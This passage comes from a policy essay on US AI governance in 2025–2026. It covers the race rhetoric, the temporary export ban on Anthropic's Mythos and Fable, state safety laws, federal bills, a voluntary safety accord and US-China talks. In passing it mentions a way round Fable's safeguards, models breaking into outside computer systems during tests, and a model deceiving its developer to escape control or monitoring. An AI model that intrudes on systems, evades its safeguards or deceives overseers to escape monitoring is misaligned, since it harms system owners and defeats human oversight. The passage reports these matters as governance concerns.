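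The study recommends managing AI as a risk, because that approach is easier to sustain and to share with other countries. Its evidence for this is weak, because the 25 statements were hand-picked and counting words cannot show that the words changed any decision. Both researchers also finished their work before June 2026, when national security officials imposed the strictest limit so far on an American AI company.

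### The race argument

From 2025 the federal government talked mostly about winning. It titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*. Some safety advocates still gave many of the plan's recommendations qualified support, Just Security reports. In December Trump signed an order seeking to pre-empt or penalise burdensome state AI rules so that the United States "wins the AI race", according to the law firm DWT (2025).

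The government paid for the Manhattan Project and the missile build-up, but AI companies mostly spend their investors' money. They would have had good commercial reasons to do so even without a rival in China. In January 2025 Trump presented Stargate, a plan for $500 billion of private investment in computing power for OpenAI. OpenAI stressed the geopolitical benefits, but Leicht points out that Trump talked almost entirely about civilian ones. The alarm over DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap model rivalled the best American ones, reached the stock market several days after the announcement, so it cannot have been the reason for Stargate.

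The race argument has had a clearer effect on regulation, where politicians have used it to remove or delay limits. That lets companies develop AI faster, but it speeds development less than a crash programme would.

Leicht also doubts that national security agencies will inevitably take over AI, and suspects that some people predict it partly because they would benefit. Large developers could use their ties to the government to keep out newcomers. Defence firms could win contracts that last for decades. Safety advocates may find Republicans more willing to protect a strategic asset than to regulate a commercial product. Soviet biologists also stood to gain from talking about American germ weapons. When other people hear repeated predictions of a takeover, they prepare for it, which makes it more likely.

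Leicht expects a takeover by the security agencies to cause five harms. Officials could dismiss outside experts by citing secrets, and the change would be very hard to undo. Other countries would get less access to advanced AI, which could lead to conflict. Investment and competition in the American AI industry might suffer. A military race could also push developers to cut corners on safety, so people who want the agencies in charge to make AI safer could end up making it less safe.

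Other critics think race arguments have already lowered safety standards. Engineers judge nuclear systems against levels of acceptable risk that go back to the Cold War, but governments have not agreed on any such levels for AI. These critics argue that AI companies and some safety organisations have set their own instead, and have used talk of an arms race and of extinction to justify putting AI into military systems too soon. They add that this harms American security by giving the military unreliable equipment. Their argument applies best to weapons, because with commercial models the government has at least once demanded more caution than the developer thought reasonable.

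### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with far greater hacking abilities than earlier ones. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that the White House's attitude then changed remarkably. Its officials had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI and trying to override state safety laws. Such a quick reversal is good evidence that the warning mattered. The warning was unusual because it came from the company that had built the model and stood to gain from a reputation for powerful products.

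The race argument still delayed the response. Trump planned to sign an order on advanced AI on 21 May but cancelled the event. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", Newsday reported. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, he had reportedly just heard from his former AI adviser David Sacks and from technology executives. Worry about China and pressure from the industry both favored delay, and it is hard to tell which mattered more.

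On 2 June Trump signed a weaker version of the order. In it he asked companies to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, and he ruled out compulsory licences. He also promised to enhance America's "global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2026). A spokesman for a safety group nevertheless told NOTUS that the order was "an immense shift" in tone.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter had arrived at 5:21 that afternoon without details of the security concern. To make sure it complied, Anthropic shut off both models for everyone.

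Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way round Fable's safeguards. The company, which had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, replied that the method had turned up only a few minor, known flaws, and that other companies' public models could find them too. If the government applied the same standard to everyone, it wrote, that would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

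The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns, as Miller reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

Security concerns led to a limit here, although the technology's high military relevance would have suggested acceleration. The order targeted foreigners, which helps explain the limit. Officials feared that foreigners would use an American product to attack computers, so withholding it conceded nothing to a rival. Anthropic kept both models and could continue developing new ones, though losing its foreign staff's help with these two may have slowed it. American officials had reacted similarly to the altered bird flu virus in 2011.

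The episode also showed that AI is unevenly entrenched. Anthropic switched off the recalled model within hours, although it says hundreds of millions of people had access to it. Nobody could have withdrawn leaded petrol that quickly in 1950. But Anthropic's customers could switch to competitors' models, which stayed on sale, so the recall is poor evidence that a government could stop the whole industry as easily.

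### Licensing without a law

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on 26 June it released the model to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies can hardly treat such requests as voluntary after what happened to Anthropic.

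The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, raises another possible motive. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February and was trying to designate the company a "supply chain risk". A grudge may have affected how harshly officials acted in June, but it does not explain why they also restricted OpenAI, which had agreed to supply the department. The think tank accepts that the order against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

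In early August the administration reportedly finished the framework the June order called for, but did not publish it. Adam Conner, who wrote the think tank's article, asks in Lawfare which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments (*The Many Open Questions*, Conner, 2026). Leicht had warned about this sort of secrecy. However, the controls on Anthropic lasted less than three weeks, so at least one security measure was easy to reverse.

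People also used the race argument against the new limits. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the limits could slow American innovation and let Chinese competitors win.

### State laws

The states had been acting on warnings about hazards for longer. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a strict safety bill in 2024, then signed a milder one, SB 53, in September 2025. Since January 2026, the law has required large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise concerns.

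Starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish similar plans and report incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million, a small sum for a company of that size.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

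None of the three laws requires a developer to slow down or get permission before releasing a model. This is what one would expect when commercial stakes are high, since publishing a plan costs much less than delaying a product. The laws could still matter later, because an auditor's report or a record of incidents might provide the evidence that the warnings of 2023 lacked.

Some members of Congress have wanted to replace state rules with a single federal law. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares one such draft, the Great American AI Act, with the laws of California and New York. The draft is broader in one respect, because it counts a catastrophe even if the deaths or damage come from more than one incident. But its definition of a reportable incident leaves out cases where a model deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring. Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework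 proposed up to then, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws.

### Bills in Congress

By mid-September 2026, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In the Senate, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and John Kennedy was preparing a bill for an AI "kill switch". *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators expected none of this legislation to advance.

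By December there were three more detailed bills, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who would test models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
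| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before each release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the 2023 letter asked for. Under the act, the regulator could cap growth in a model's capabilities or in its inputs, such as computing power. It could also require people to keep supervising AI research, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow a ban on fully automating that research. Developers would be liable if unintended behavior by their models harmed others.

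Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost at once. Eighteen months is a long delay, given that the first federal limit on Mythos came less than three months after Mythos was announced. The bill is still a discussion draft, and only one of its sponsors is a Republican. The FRONTIER Act began in July with sponsors from both parties, but its original Republican co-leader, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the revised version.

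Companies have also tried to shape the law. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and blamed the company's business interests. Anthropic may also have thought a stronger bill could not pass. DuPont acted similarly in 1986, when it supported limits on CFCs. In both cases the company's support made some limit more likely but a strict limit less likely.

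### The September accord and the data centres

In the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems during tests. In September, a coalition of consumer and safety groups told Senate leaders that voluntary promises were no longer enough. On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed another voluntary agreement, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

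The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. A White House task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, began work in October and told laboratories to report incidents. That instruction matches the summer's break-ins, which suggests that they influenced it.

On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on the first deadlines. By the end of the year, each company must hire an outside auditor and set up a team to monitor its models, but it faces no penalty for being late (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

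Trump also used the September event to support building more data centres, as TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026) reported. The government promised more supervision and faster growth on the same day, much as Kennedy signed the test ban while the Joint Chiefs secured more underground tests.

A poll for the newsletter Transformer found that many voters would like the next president to back a slowdown in AI. The Center for American Progress says that people increasingly express their distrust of AI as anger at data centres.

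Opponents can contest a data centre locally in a way they cannot contest a model on the internet, because the building needs land, electricity and usually a local permit. Campaigners against nuclear power similarly used hearings over individual sites. But a company can often build in another town, so a single local victory matters less. Many residents object to noise, water use or higher electricity bills, and would not mind if the company trained the same model elsewhere. Their opposition could slow AI down even though they are not responding to warnings about its dangers.

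### Washington and Beijing

In late September Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the name they now prefer for AI. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed on a channel for dealing with AI incidents (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). The channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed on in June 1963, which helped them avoid misunderstandings but did not limit any weapons.

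Within a week Trump was rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). After meeting Xi again in Shenzhen in November, he said the United States and China had agreed they needed some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

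The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that none of the written statements released after the talks included this promise. Even a written promise would be very difficult to verify, because an inspector would have to see how an army makes its decisions, and few armies would allow that.
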